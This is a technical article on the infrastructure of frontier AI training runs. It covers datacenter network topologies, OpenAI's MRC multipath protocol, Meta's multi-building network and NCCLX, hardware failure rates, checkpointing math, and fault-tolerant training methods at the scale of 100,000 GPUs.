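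Colossus had this problem by 2026. The original data center, now called Colossus 1, has more than 220,000 GPUs of different types, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The mixed chips, an aging network and communication delays had kept SpaceX from using it together with two other campuses more than 10 miles away, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX rented it to Anthropic. The newer sites have only Blackwell chips, which SpaceX uses to train its next model, Grok 5, and to supply computing power to Anthropic, according to a SpaceX filing cited by 凤凰网.

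xAI had trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, although headlines about the deal suggested that the site could not train Grok at all. The reported difficulty was in making it part of a larger system. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fiber, while Araujo and colleagues measured 6.5 microseconds for a short message to cross one of their test clusters. The extra delay matters little when chips exchange gradients once per step, as PaLM's two pods did, but it would severely slow tensor parallelism.

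The number of chips in a metropolitan area may be a poor guide to the size of a possible run. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, defines Colossus II as data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, and describes them as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". If that is accurate, one job could extend across the state line, though the definition does not establish that any job has.

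### Do runs lag sites by one to two years?

The delay between the first site of a given size and the first training run of that size depends heavily on which run and which dates one compares. Colossus reached 100,000 chips in September 2024, and OpenAI announced the first unambiguous pretraining run of that size in September 2026. These dates seem to fit a simple rule that the largest run reaches a given size one to two years after the largest site.

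| Site and size | When the site reached it | Run | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 100,000 | September 2024 | GPT-6 Astra, released September 2026 | 24 months |
| Colossus, 100,000 | September 2024 | Grok 3, pretrained by January 2025, if it used the whole site | 4 months |
| Colossus, 200,000 | Between December 2024 and May 2025 | Grok 4, released July 2025, if it used the whole site | 7 months |
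| Meta, more than 100,000 | October 2024 | No completed run documented | Unknown |

The 24-month gap is measured to Astra's release, but developers finish pretraining well before release. Brockman recalled in the interview with Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, seven months before its release. If Astra was released equally long after pretraining, its pretraining ended around February 2026 and the gap is 17 months. The actual time between Astra's pretraining and release is unknown, and OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety tests, so 17 to 24 months is only a reasonable range.

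That gap is also between one company's site and another's run, so it does not show that OpenAI had a 100,000-GPU cluster ready for a year and a half. For OpenAI alone, the run can be compared only with the company's total capacity, which Epoch AI puts at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew at a steady rate, it would have passed 253,000, the equivalent of Astra's 100,000 GPUs, around September 2024. By this measure, too, the run came up to two years later. But in 2024 those chips served users and ran experiments, and OpenAI could never have put them all into one run.

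Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 had 24,576 GPUs. Within a little more than a year, the company had used 32,000 GPUs in a single pretraining run, which it disclosed by April 2025.

Delays in publication make the lag between sites and runs look longer than it is. Companies announce a site when it opens or earlier, but they may publish the size of a run a year later in a technical paper, or never. OpenAI's 50,000- and 75,000-GPU jobs became public only in May 2026, and the paper does not date them. In the public record, the lag at 100,000 chips is therefore roughly one to two years, but the real lag was probably shorter.

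xAI is the likely exception. It built Colossus to train one model and began using it almost immediately, and in 2024 it had far fewer users to serve than OpenAI. If Grok 3 ran on most of the first 100,000 GPUs, xAI's lag was a few months, and Astra was not the first pretraining run near that size. The case rests on dates and estimates of compute, since xAI has given the size of the site and never clearly that of the run.

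By 2026 xAI fit that description less well. It was training seven models at once, its parent company was renting hundreds of thousands of GPUs to a competitor, and Grok 5, which Musk had planned to release in the first quarter, was still unreleased in December, according to 凤凰网.

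## Networks that let 100,000 chips work in step

In synchronous training, one late chip or message holds up the whole run, and adding chips makes a delay more likely. Suppose each chip is late in one step out of 10,000, independently of the others. With 1,000 chips, at least one is late in about one step out of 10. With the 16,384 chips used to train Llama 3.1, this happens in about four steps out of five, and with 100,000, in almost every step.

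### Why the longest wait grows

Adding chips also lengthens the longest delay in each step. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) timed about 300,000 exchanges of data while fine-tuning four language models on small groups of GPUs. GPUs doing identical work reached the same exchange hundreds or thousands of microseconds apart. In a server with eight GPUs, waiting for the last GPU could take up nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time.

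Most of the waiting (78%) came from small differences in how long the GPUs took over the same matrix multiplications. The slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next, so replacing a faulty chip would not have helped. Fixing the GPUs' clock speeds reduced the differences but slowed training by up to 14%.

Devraj and colleagues modeled the expected time of the slowest of *n* GPUs as

*μ* + *σ*(ln(*n*/4) + 0.577)

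Here *μ* and *σ* describe how the slowest time varies among groups of four GPUs. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of *n* adds the same amount. The model, fitted to a run on four GPUs, correctly predicted the variation on up to 128 GPUs. If it held at larger sizes, going from 128 GPUs to 131,072 would add twice as much delay as going from four to 128. The increase could be larger, because extreme delays were more common in the measurements than the formula's assumptions imply. On the other hand, only data parallelism involves the whole run, and its exchanges can happen just once per step.

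A faster network can't shorten this kind of waiting, but a better one can avoid adding more delays. A single training step can involve many millions of transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), so even if only one transfer in a million is late, such a step will have several late transfers. The usual causes are congestion, when too much data is sent over the same link, and faults in links and switches.

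### Two tiers of switches instead of three

Each GPU in a large cluster typically has its own network card, which connects to a switch, a machine that forwards data between its ports. No switch has 100,000 ports, so engineers arrange switches in tiers. Araujo and colleagues calculate how many cards such a network can connect with switches that each handle 51.2 terabits a second, enough for 64 ports at a card's speed of 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s).

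For all cards to send at full speed at once, each switch below the top tier needs as many links going up as down. A bottom switch with 64 ports therefore connects to 32 cards and 32 middle switches. A pod of 32 bottom switches and 32 middle switches connects 32 × 32 = 1,024 cards. A top switch uses all 64 ports to connect downward, one to each pod, so the network can have 64 pods, or 65,536 cards. Reaching 100,000 cards would take a fourth tier, slower connections between pods, or several separate networks.

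OpenAI split each card's 800 Gb/s connection into eight 100 Gb/s links, each going to a different switch. The same switch can handle 512 of these slower links. Each bottom switch connects to 256 cards and 256 upper switches, and each upper switch connects to 512 bottom switches. Two tiers therefore reach 512 × 256 = 131,072 cards. This network carries only an eighth of each card's traffic, so OpenAI builds eight identical parallel networks, called planes.

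Switches with *k* ports can connect *k*²/2 cards in two tiers and *k*³/4 in three. Splitting each card's connection eight ways multiplies *k* by eight, so two tiers can connect 64 times as many cards.

| | Three tiers, 800 Gb/s links | Two tiers, eight planes of 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ports per switch | 64 | 512 |
| Maximum number of cards | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches at that size | 5,120 | 6,144 |
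| Switches on the longest path | 5 | 3 |
| Cards that share a bottom switch | 32 | 256 |
| Loss if a link from a bottom switch to the next tier fails | 3% of the switch's upward capacity | 0.4% of its upward capacity, in one plane |
| Loss if a link from a card fails | The card's whole connection | An eighth of the card's bandwidth |

The two-tier network needs three fifths as many switches per card as the three-tier network, and two thirds as many optical parts because it has two levels of links instead of three. The last row matters most for a long run, because one link failure cuts off a GPU and stops the job if its card has only one link, while a card with eight links can keep working with seven.

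The jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs that Araujo and colleagues describe ran on a slightly different network, with four planes of 200 Gb/s. At that speed a switch has 256 ports, so two tiers reach only 32,768 cards at full bandwidth, fewer than half the GPUs in the larger job. The paper doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI may have built a separate network, or rail, for each of the four cards in a server. GPUs on different rails can still exchange data through NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between nearby GPUs. Four rails would reach 131,072 cards, which matches the 128K limit that *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) gives for Nvidia's own two-tier design with four planes.

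The limit also rises with each generation of switches. In October 2026 Meta presented a switch that handles 102.4 terabits a second (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026, *OCP Summit 2026*). If engineers split that capacity into 1,024 ports of 100 gigabits a second, two tiers of these switches could connect 524,288 cards.

### How MRC spreads data over many paths

A network with many planes works well only if data spreads evenly across them. RoCE, the usual protocol for moving data between GPUs over Ethernet, sends each stream along one path so that the data arrives in order. If the switches put two streams on the same link, both slow down while other links sit idle. A single stream would also use only one of the eight planes.

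OpenAI therefore spent two years developing a new protocol, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), with Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Intel. When two network cards connect, MRC typically chooses 128 to 256 paths between them, with the same number on each plane. Like other protocols, it breaks the data into packets, but it rotates through the paths, sending each packet along the next one. With 4-kilobyte packets and 256 paths, a one-megabyte message puts about one packet on each path.

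The packets arrive out of order because some paths are slower than others. Each packet carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving card can store the data without waiting for earlier packets. The receiver reports which packets have arrived, and the sender resends only the missing ones.

MRC handles slow paths and broken paths differently. When a queue builds up inside the network, the switch marks some of the packets. The receiver reports the marks, and the sender avoids those paths for a while. If the queue is full, the switch can cut off a packet's data and forward only the header, which prompts the receiver to request the packet again. A packet that is lost entirely has therefore probably hit a fault. The sender immediately stops using that path, replaces it with another on the same plane, and resends the packet. It later sends test packets along the old path and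 starts using it again if enough of them get through.

MRC can detect a broken path and move traffic off it within a few tens of microseconds. In a conventional network, the switches work out new routes after a failure, which can take seconds or tens of seconds, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI turned off the switches' automatic rerouting because it would interfere with MRC. After MRC moved traffic away from a fault, the switches would change the routes and upset the new balance. Instead, the sending network card writes the whole route into each packet's destination address, as a list of switches. Each switch removes its own entry from the front of the list, finds the next one in a fixed table, and forwards the packet. Engineers set up the table when they install the switch and generally don't change it afterward.

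Fixed routes also make faults easier to find. Software on every server sends test packets to nearby switches and back, and together these packets check every link in the network each millisecond. If packets return from the bottom switch but not from the one above it, the fault must be in the upper switch or the link to it.

Araujo and colleagues compared MRC with RoCE on 64 GPUs performing a ring all-reduce. With a single connection, RoCE generally reached only about half the possible speed on large messages. Splitting each transfer over several connections helped, but using more than eight added little. MRC with one connection was faster than RoCE with 16. When the researchers deliberately dropped one packet in 1,000, MRC lost little speed on large messages, but at one in 100 it reached only about a third of the intended speed. They had no large cluster on which to compare the two protocols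 directly.

### Faults during OpenAI's training runs

During a real training job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part in a bottom switch briefly cut one link to each of three servers. The whole job slowed by about 25% for around a minute, then returned to normal speed. With four GPUs per server, only about one server in 4,000 was affected, but each affected network card had lost one of its four links, and all the other GPUs had to wait for those cards. Before MRC, losing a card's link would have ended the job.

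Faults higher in the network had much less effect. One of the four upper switches that OpenAI rebooted during the 75,000-GPU job had stayed on but stopped forwarding packets. About a quarter of the job's connections lost a total of roughly 580,000 packets, and training slowed briefly while MRC moved the traffic to other paths. The job no longer depended on the switch by the time monitoring software rebooted it, so the reboot had no effect. Links between switches also failed briefly several times a minute in one large job, but with so little effect that OpenAI made repairing them a low priority.

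When the 75,000-GPU job started without a list of broken links, it lost fewer than five packets per connection in the first minute while MRC detected the faults.

The network card is still a weak point because all four of its links pass through one optical module. If that module fails, the connections fail too. Araujo and colleagues saw this happen in large jobs, though rarely. Their paper shows that jobs of 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs survived faults that would previously have interrupted them. It doesn't show how often faults still stopped a run, because the researchers, who also helped design MRC, chose which incidents to publish.

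OpenAI uses MRC on all its largest GB200 supercomputers, including the one in Abilene, Texas. So GPT-6 Astra's training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at OpenAI's Texas site, probably depended on MRC.

### Fixed routes or adaptive switches

Nvidia helped develop MRC but also sells a rival design, Spectrum-X, in which the card picks a plane for each packet and the switches choose the path within it. Each switch forwards the packet through one of the ports with the shortest queues. Khashab and colleagues argue that planes and paths need separate controls because they become congested for different reasons. If one mechanism chooses both, a brief queue on one path can look like a problem with the destination and make the card slow down unnecessarily.

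In Nvidia's test on 32 servers, a system that used a single mechanism to choose both the plane and the path varied between 55 and 80 gigabytes a second on large messages, while Spectrum-X reached about 92. That system resembles MRC, but Khashab and colleagues do not identify it as MRC. Araujo and colleagues measured 92 gigabytes a second for MRC on 42,000 GPUs, but with easier traffic, since each server exchanged data only with a neighbor, while every server in Nvidia's test sent data to all the others. Neither result shows which approach is better for a large training run.

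Both groups agree that a network has to react to faults quickly. Nvidia simulated a cluster of 256,000 GPUs with four planes and a deliberately high rate of link failures. The table shows how much longer the slowest exchanges (99th percentile) took, depending on how quickly cards stopped using a failed link.

| Time to stop using a failed link | Increase in the time of the slowest exchanges |
|---|---|
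| Up to 10 milliseconds | 20% |
| 100 milliseconds | 53% |
| 300 milliseconds | 260% |

The 20% is unavoidable because an affected card has only three links left. In a separate test on real hardware, Spectrum-X recovered from a failed link in under 3 milliseconds, compared with 1.08 seconds for a method that ran in software instead of on the card's own circuits.

### Meta's network across several buildings

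Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs was too big for one building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network that joins several nearby data centers. Each building has three tiers of switches and several zones. Compared with messages within a rack, messages take seven times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings.

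The network also has less capacity over longer distances. Links between zones and between buildings can carry only 1/2.8 of the traffic that the GPUs could send at full speed (1:2.8 oversubscription). The ratio had been 1:7 for Llama 3. OpenAI's design gives every pair of GPUs about the same bandwidth, so it matters less which GPUs a job uses. Meta instead relied on software that takes distance into account. Its scheduler puts neighboring parts of a job as close together as possible, and its communication library, NCCLX, a modified version of Nvidia's standard NCCL, adjusts how GPUs exchange data.

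Long delays especially slow ring methods, because each round adds a delay and a ring all-gather across 1,024 chips takes 1,023 rounds. Meta therefore also used recursive doubling, the second half of the pattern that Facebook had used for ResNet-50 in 2017. Each chip swaps data with a new partner every round, and the amount doubles from one round to the next, so 1,024 chips need only 10 rounds.

Meta also found that it was fastest for each GPU to swap data with its most distant partner first. Because the first swap is the smallest, this order sends the least data over the slow links between buildings and the most between neighbors.

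Meta kept a ring for the all-reduce that combines gradients from different copies of the model at the end of each step. These transfers are so large that bandwidth matters more than the delay per round. In a ring, each GPU sends to only one other at a time, which limits congestion on the links between buildings.

NCCLX also sends large messages directly from one GPU's memory to another's. NCCL first copies the data into a buffer and sends it in small chunks, waiting for the receiver to make room, which works poorly over long distances. For example, a network card that can send 50 gigabytes a second and waits 100 microseconds for a reply needs 5 megabytes in transit to keep the link busy, but Meta's chunks were at most half a megabyte for some transfers. Direct transfers performed poorly at first because GPUs could flood the switches with data, so Meta limited the amount in transit, with higher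 limits for longer distances.

NCCLX made Llama 4's training steps up to 12% faster than NCCL did. The gain was larger at job startup, when all the GPUs have to find one another and set up their connections. With 96,000 GPUs, startup took more than four minutes with NCCL, partly because processes had to contact a single server one after another. NCCLX was up to 11 times faster, which would cut four minutes to about 22 seconds. This time is saved again whenever a hardware failure forces a restart.

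Meta measured startup at the scale of 96,000 GPUs by running 32 processes on each of 3,072 ordinary servers, with software imitating the GPUs and network cards. This is a reasonable test of startup, which consists mainly of processes exchanging small messages, but it is not evidence of a training run on 96,000 GPUs.

Meta has since changed its network design again. In August 2026 it announced its own protocol for AI training over Ethernet, described in *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026).

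### What 72-GPU racks change

The networks described so far connect servers or racks, while NVLink connects the GPUs within them. For years it joined only the eight GPUs in a server, but in the GB200 and GB300 systems it joins all 72 in a rack. According to NVIDIA, each GPU in a GB300 rack has 1.8 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, or 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. Its network card can send 100 gigabytes a second.

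NVLink is therefore nine times as fast as the network outside the rack. In the A100 servers of 2021, it was 12 times as fast as the outside network, but it connected fewer GPUs.

This removes the eight-GPU limit on tensor parallelism that shaped Llama 3.1's layout. A developer can divide each layer among 16 or 32 GPUs without sending partial results over the slower network. But the more GPUs share a layer, the less arithmetic each one does between exchanges, so dividing a layer among all 72 would not necessarily make training faster.

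Expert parallelism benefits more directly, because any GPU may have to send tokens to any other. The 64 GPUs that held DeepSeek-V3's experts would all fit in one of Nvidia's racks, where NVLink directly connects every GPU to every other. DeepSeek limited where each token could go because of the traffic between servers, which using a single rack would remove.

The network between racks can then carry mainly gradients, which GPUs can send while they are still computing. In Nvidia's tests with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs reduced the speed of each GPU by only 1.5%. Those 1,024 GPUs fill only about 14 racks, though, while a run on 100,000 would need roughly 1,400.

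GPUs in larger groups also spend more time waiting for the slowest one. Devraj and colleagues used their measurements from eight GPUs to simulate a group of 72. To keep communication to 12% of each step, the group needed 3.3 times as much NVLink bandwidth per GPU as a standard simulation predicted, because the standard one treats all the GPUs as ready at the same moment. Doubling the group to 144 GPUs added enough communication time to cancel the gain from doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 terabytes a second.

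Manufacturers nevertheless plan to connect up to 1,152 GPUs this way. By the same logarithmic formula, going from 72 GPUs to 1,152 would add about a quarter more waiting than going from eight to 72 does.

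## Hardware failures and the time they cost

OpenAI's MRC protocol can route traffic around a broken link, but it can't replace a broken GPU. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops the whole run. Engineers or their software must then find the fault, swap in a healthy server, restart the job and repeat some of the work. As runs use more chips, these stops become more frequent and longer.

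### Why larger runs fail more often

If a server fails on average once every 150 days, a group of 150 servers has about one failure a day, and a group of 1,500 has ten. In general, if each server fails independently at a constant rate *r*, then *N* servers have *Nr* failures a day, and the average time between failures is

1/(*Nr*)

Doubling the number of servers halves the time between failures. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, compared this relationship with 11 months of records from two Meta clusters and found that it held for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours, and one on 131,072 GPUs every 14 minutes.

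A projection of failures from one cluster to another can easily be wrong by a factor of three, because failure rates vary. The smaller cluster had only 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers a day. On the larger one, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year as engineers fixed a driver bug and added checks that caught new kinds of fault. Reliability also varies between servers. Meta identified 40 "lemon" servers that kept causing failures, and removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%.

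### How often to save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a run needs to resume, including the parameters, Adam's running averages and the position in the training data. After a failure, the run loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps completed since it was saved. Saving more often reduces the amount of repeated work but takes more time away from training.

Let *s* be the time that a save takes, *T* the interval between saves and *F* the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share *s*/*T* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and costs *T*/2 of repeated work, so the total share lost is

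*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*F*)

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out. Setting them equal gives the square-root rule, which dates from 1974:

*T* = √(2*sF*)

If a save takes one minute and failures come every 50 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 50), or 10 minutes. The run then spends 10% of its time saving and another 10% repeating work lost to failures.

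At the best interval, the total loss is √(2*s*/*F*). A run with six times as many chips has a sixth of the time between failures, so its saves must be six times faster to keep the loss the same. The table gives the best interval and the loss for several cases.

| Time between failures | If a save takes 1 minute | If a save takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Every 19 minutes, 11% lost | Every 8 minutes, 4% lost |
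| 50 minutes | Every 10 minutes, 20% lost | Every 4 minutes, 8% lost |
| 18 minutes | Every 6 minutes, 33% lost | Every 2.4 minutes, 14% lost |

Developers can shorten the interruption by copying the GPUs' data into the servers' ordinary memory, then resuming training while the CPUs write the data to storage. According to *Gemini*, Google kept redundant copies of Gemini Ultra in memory, so after a failure it could restore the model from an intact copy instead of from storage.

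The square-root rule leaves out the time it takes to restart the job. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a version that includes it. If restarting takes 10 minutes, the best interval in the 50-minute example rises from 10 minutes to 12. Changing the interval doesn't reduce the 10 minutes lost to restarting after each failure.

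Faster loading also helps little if the rest of the restart is slow. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight recovery methods on eight GPUs. In one common setup, restoring from another GPU's memory took 17 milliseconds, but reconnecting the GPUs can take seconds. Overheads measured on eight GPUs don't apply to a large cluster, where reconnecting takes even longer.

### Meta's failures on 16,384 and 32,000 GPUs

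Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected and happened about once every 3.1 hours, or 3.8 times a day per 1,000 servers. Effective training time still exceeded 90%, and software handled all but three interruptions without much human help.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, about 40% fewer than Llama 3.1's training run, but it used twice as many servers and still stopped about every 2.6 hours. Effective training time was 95% to 97%, so failures were not yet a serious obstacle at this size.

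The table compares the causes of unexpected interruptions in the two jobs. The percentages are calculated from Meta's counts.

| Cause | Llama 3.1, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, other than its memory | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
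| Communication timeouts | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), including other numerical errors |
| Everything else | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in GPU faults to fixes for specific problems and to the quick removal of faulty GPUs. Memory then became the leading cause of failures. Many of the PCIe failures came from a firmware bug that locked storage drives in read-only mode, which can stop a run even though the drives do none of the arithmetic.

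A communication timeout occurs when one GPU waits several minutes for an exchange that another never started, so the GPU that reports the error may be healthy. Meta's diagnostic software collects records from every GPU and traces which ones are waiting for which others until it reaches one that isn't waiting for another. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

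### The 44% estimate for 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues expected failures to become a much bigger problem at about 100,000 GPUs, partly because recovery takes longer. Finding a replacement server can take up to five minutes unless spares are kept ready. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's modified software. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

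Better software can remove some of this delay. Jiang and colleagues cut the time to set up connections on 2,048 GPUs from 1,047 seconds to under five, mainly by making processes wait for one another less often. Setup took under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs.

Some failures don't require new hardware. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance.

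Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes and the full recovery time at 10 minutes. That leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, an effective training time of 44%, which they call unacceptable.

However, the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job implies an interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, not every 18. At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs fill 12,500 servers, which would have about 29 interruptions a day at the job's rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the 18 minutes to Meta's studies in one place and to production data in another, but do not explain the difference.

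The figure may come from Meta's older research cluster, where Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a cluster of 98,304 GPUs would have a failure every 18.0 minutes. Neither paper confirms that this is the source. If it is, the 44% combines the failure rate of an A100 cluster with the recovery time of a newer H100 cluster.

With a failure every 50 minutes and the same 10-minute recovery, training would run for 40 of every 50 minutes, or 80% of the time. Both estimates leave out the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating work done since the last checkpoint. If each save took 10 seconds and saves were spaced at the interval that loses the least time, including this time would lower the 80% to roughly 73%.

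Whether tripling the size of a run is worthwhile depends on the assumed failure rate. At 96% effective training time, 32,000 GPUs do as much work as 31,000 that never stop. At 44%, 98,304 GPUs do the work of 43,000, only 40% more than the smaller run. At 80%, they do the work of 79,000, about 2.5 times as much as the smaller run.

### Twelve replicas that fail separately

Meta dealt with failures by letting most of the run continue while one part recovered. It divided 98,304 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. Each replica was within one data center building, so only gradients had to travel between buildings.

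If a GPU in one replica fails during step 99, the other 11 replicas wait up to 60 seconds for that replica's gradients and then treat it as lost. In each surviving replica, the GPUs check whether all of them finished the exchange. If they did, they update the parameters. Otherwise they discard their gradients and repeat the step. The 11 replicas then continue training while the failed one gets a replacement server and restarts.

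Suppose the failed replica is ready to return as the others begin step 150. While the healthy replicas compute their gradients for that step, it copies their parameters and Adam's averages as of the end of step 149. It has no gradient of its own, so it contributes zeros to the all-reduce, which leaves the total unchanged. All 12 replicas then use that total to make the same update to the same parameters, and they train together from step 151.

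The standard communication software could not add or remove participants in this way without restarting every GPU. Meta therefore wrote its own all-reduce, in which CPUs control which participants are included and GPUs move the data. It was about as fast as the standard version.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a failure would stop the whole run for three minutes instead of 10. For the other seven minutes of the recovery, 11 of the 12 replicas would keep training. With a failure every 18 minutes, effective training time would be

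(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%

The printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%. The 80% figure is correct for 12 replicas, so the 18 is probably a misprint.

| Time between failures | Whole run restarts | One replica restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes, Meta's assumption | 44% | 80% |
| 50 minutes, from the 32,000-GPU job | 80% | 93% |

Meta tested the method once with 98,000 H100s, in a short experiment rather than a full training run. Engineers deliberately stopped one replica. The others took about three minutes to detect the failure, adjust and repeat the step, and the replica's return later added about 100 seconds, for a total stall of nearly five minutes. Half of the three-minute delay came from a bug and from software that smooths sudden changes in power use. Meta fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the delay from the power software, but had not yet repeated the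 test. With the measured stall, the 80% would be about 72%.

The evidence on model quality comes from much smaller runs, on 256 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens while repeatedly removing replicas. In the harshest test, three replicas disappeared at a time for 4,000 steps. The error fluctuated after each removal but returned to the level of an uninterrupted run. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working reduced the fluctuations. These results make lasting damage at full scale unlikely but don't rule it out.

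### Google's smaller interruptions

Google has used a related method in a complete training run. When hardware fails, training continues on fewer "slices", or groups of TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that each interruption then delays training by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when the whole job waited for replacement machines. While the failed slice recovers, training runs at about 97% of full speed.

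Google's chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to these adjustments and half to rare cases in which the adjustments failed. Of the steps computed, 4.5% were repeats or rollbacks while engineers investigated problems with the model, so about 89% of the total time went into new steps. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier and smaller run, for Gemini 1.0, lost only 3% of its time to interruptions.

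The Gemini 2.5 run had hardware interruptions several times an hour. At Llama 3.1's failure rate per chip, two full pods (17,920 chips) would have had one only about every three hours. Either the run used several times as many chips, or Google recorded many more interruptions per chip because of its hardware and how it counted them.

Failures are also easier to work around in Google's pods than in ordinary clusters. Since TPU v4, each rack has held a block of 64 chips, and optical switches with tiny movable mirrors connect the blocks. If a block fails, the switches can connect a spare from elsewhere in the pod. The latest pod, Ironwood, has 144 blocks, so it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 16 blocks as spares.

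Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, a more radical design, drops strict synchronization by having separate groups of chips train their own copies of the model. Each group regularly sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for every group. In the simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), 150,000 chips did useful work 72% of the time if every failure stopped the run, 88% if the run could continue with fewer chips, and 99% if the chips trained in 16 separate groups. The simulations assume each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as in Llama 3.1's run, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

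### Redundant work on 600,000 GPUs

Another way to survive failures is to give the same data to more than one group of GPUs. With plain replication, three groups compute every gradient, so the run survives the loss of any two of them but does three times the work.

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces that overhead by having groups do the extra work only when it is needed. In an example with nine groups, the batch is split into nine parts, and each group has a list of three parts. While all nine groups are working, each computes only the first part on its list. If one group fails, the other eight can't cover nine parts by computing one each, so they all compute two. After further failures, the software reorders the lists so that the surviving groups still cover every part with as little work as possible. The run restarts only when a part is missing from every surviving group's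 list.

A single failure doubles the work in each later step until the next full restart, but many further failures may add little more. With 600 groups and 20 parts on each list, a run would survive an average of 426 failures before a restart, while doing 2.8 times the normal amount of work. Plain replication with the same protection would require 20 times the normal amount.

Lee and colleagues tested SPARe only in simulation. They extrapolated Llama 3.1's failure rate to one failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs and every five minutes at 600,000, and assumed that a full restart of the larger cluster takes an hour. Under these conditions, a run that relied on checkpoints alone made almost no progress. Runs with SPARe took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as a run without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for the best form of plain replication.

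That advantage over replication doesn't make SPARe attractive at today's sizes. By Meta's pessimistic estimate, training with its 12 replicas on 98,000 GPUs would take only 1.25 times as long as it would without failures. At 600,000 GPUs, a three-minute stall every five minutes would leave at most 40% of the time for training, so Meta's method would take at least 2.5 times as long, about the same as SPARe. Lee and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

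### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than the failures described so far, which stop the run. A chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, usually because of a defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long use. In synchronous training, the all-reduce spreads a single wrong gradient to every replica.

Some hardware faults make the training error jump or produce invalid values, but others are harder to notice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that a model's training error can look normal while its parameters drift away from those of a model trained on healthy hardware. Checkpoints saved after such a fault contain its effects, so engineers may have to go back to a much older one.

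In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced all 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped above 10 million. Meta found the responsible server by working out which one had stored them.

The standard test for faulty hardware is to run the same calculation twice. Changes in the order of operations can alter the last digits of a result, so engineers first have to make the software exactly repeatable. Any remaining difference then points to the hardware. When a training step's measurements look suspicious, Google immediately repeats the step and compares intermediate results from each chip to find the source. This takes a few minutes, whereas on earlier runs it could take many hours.

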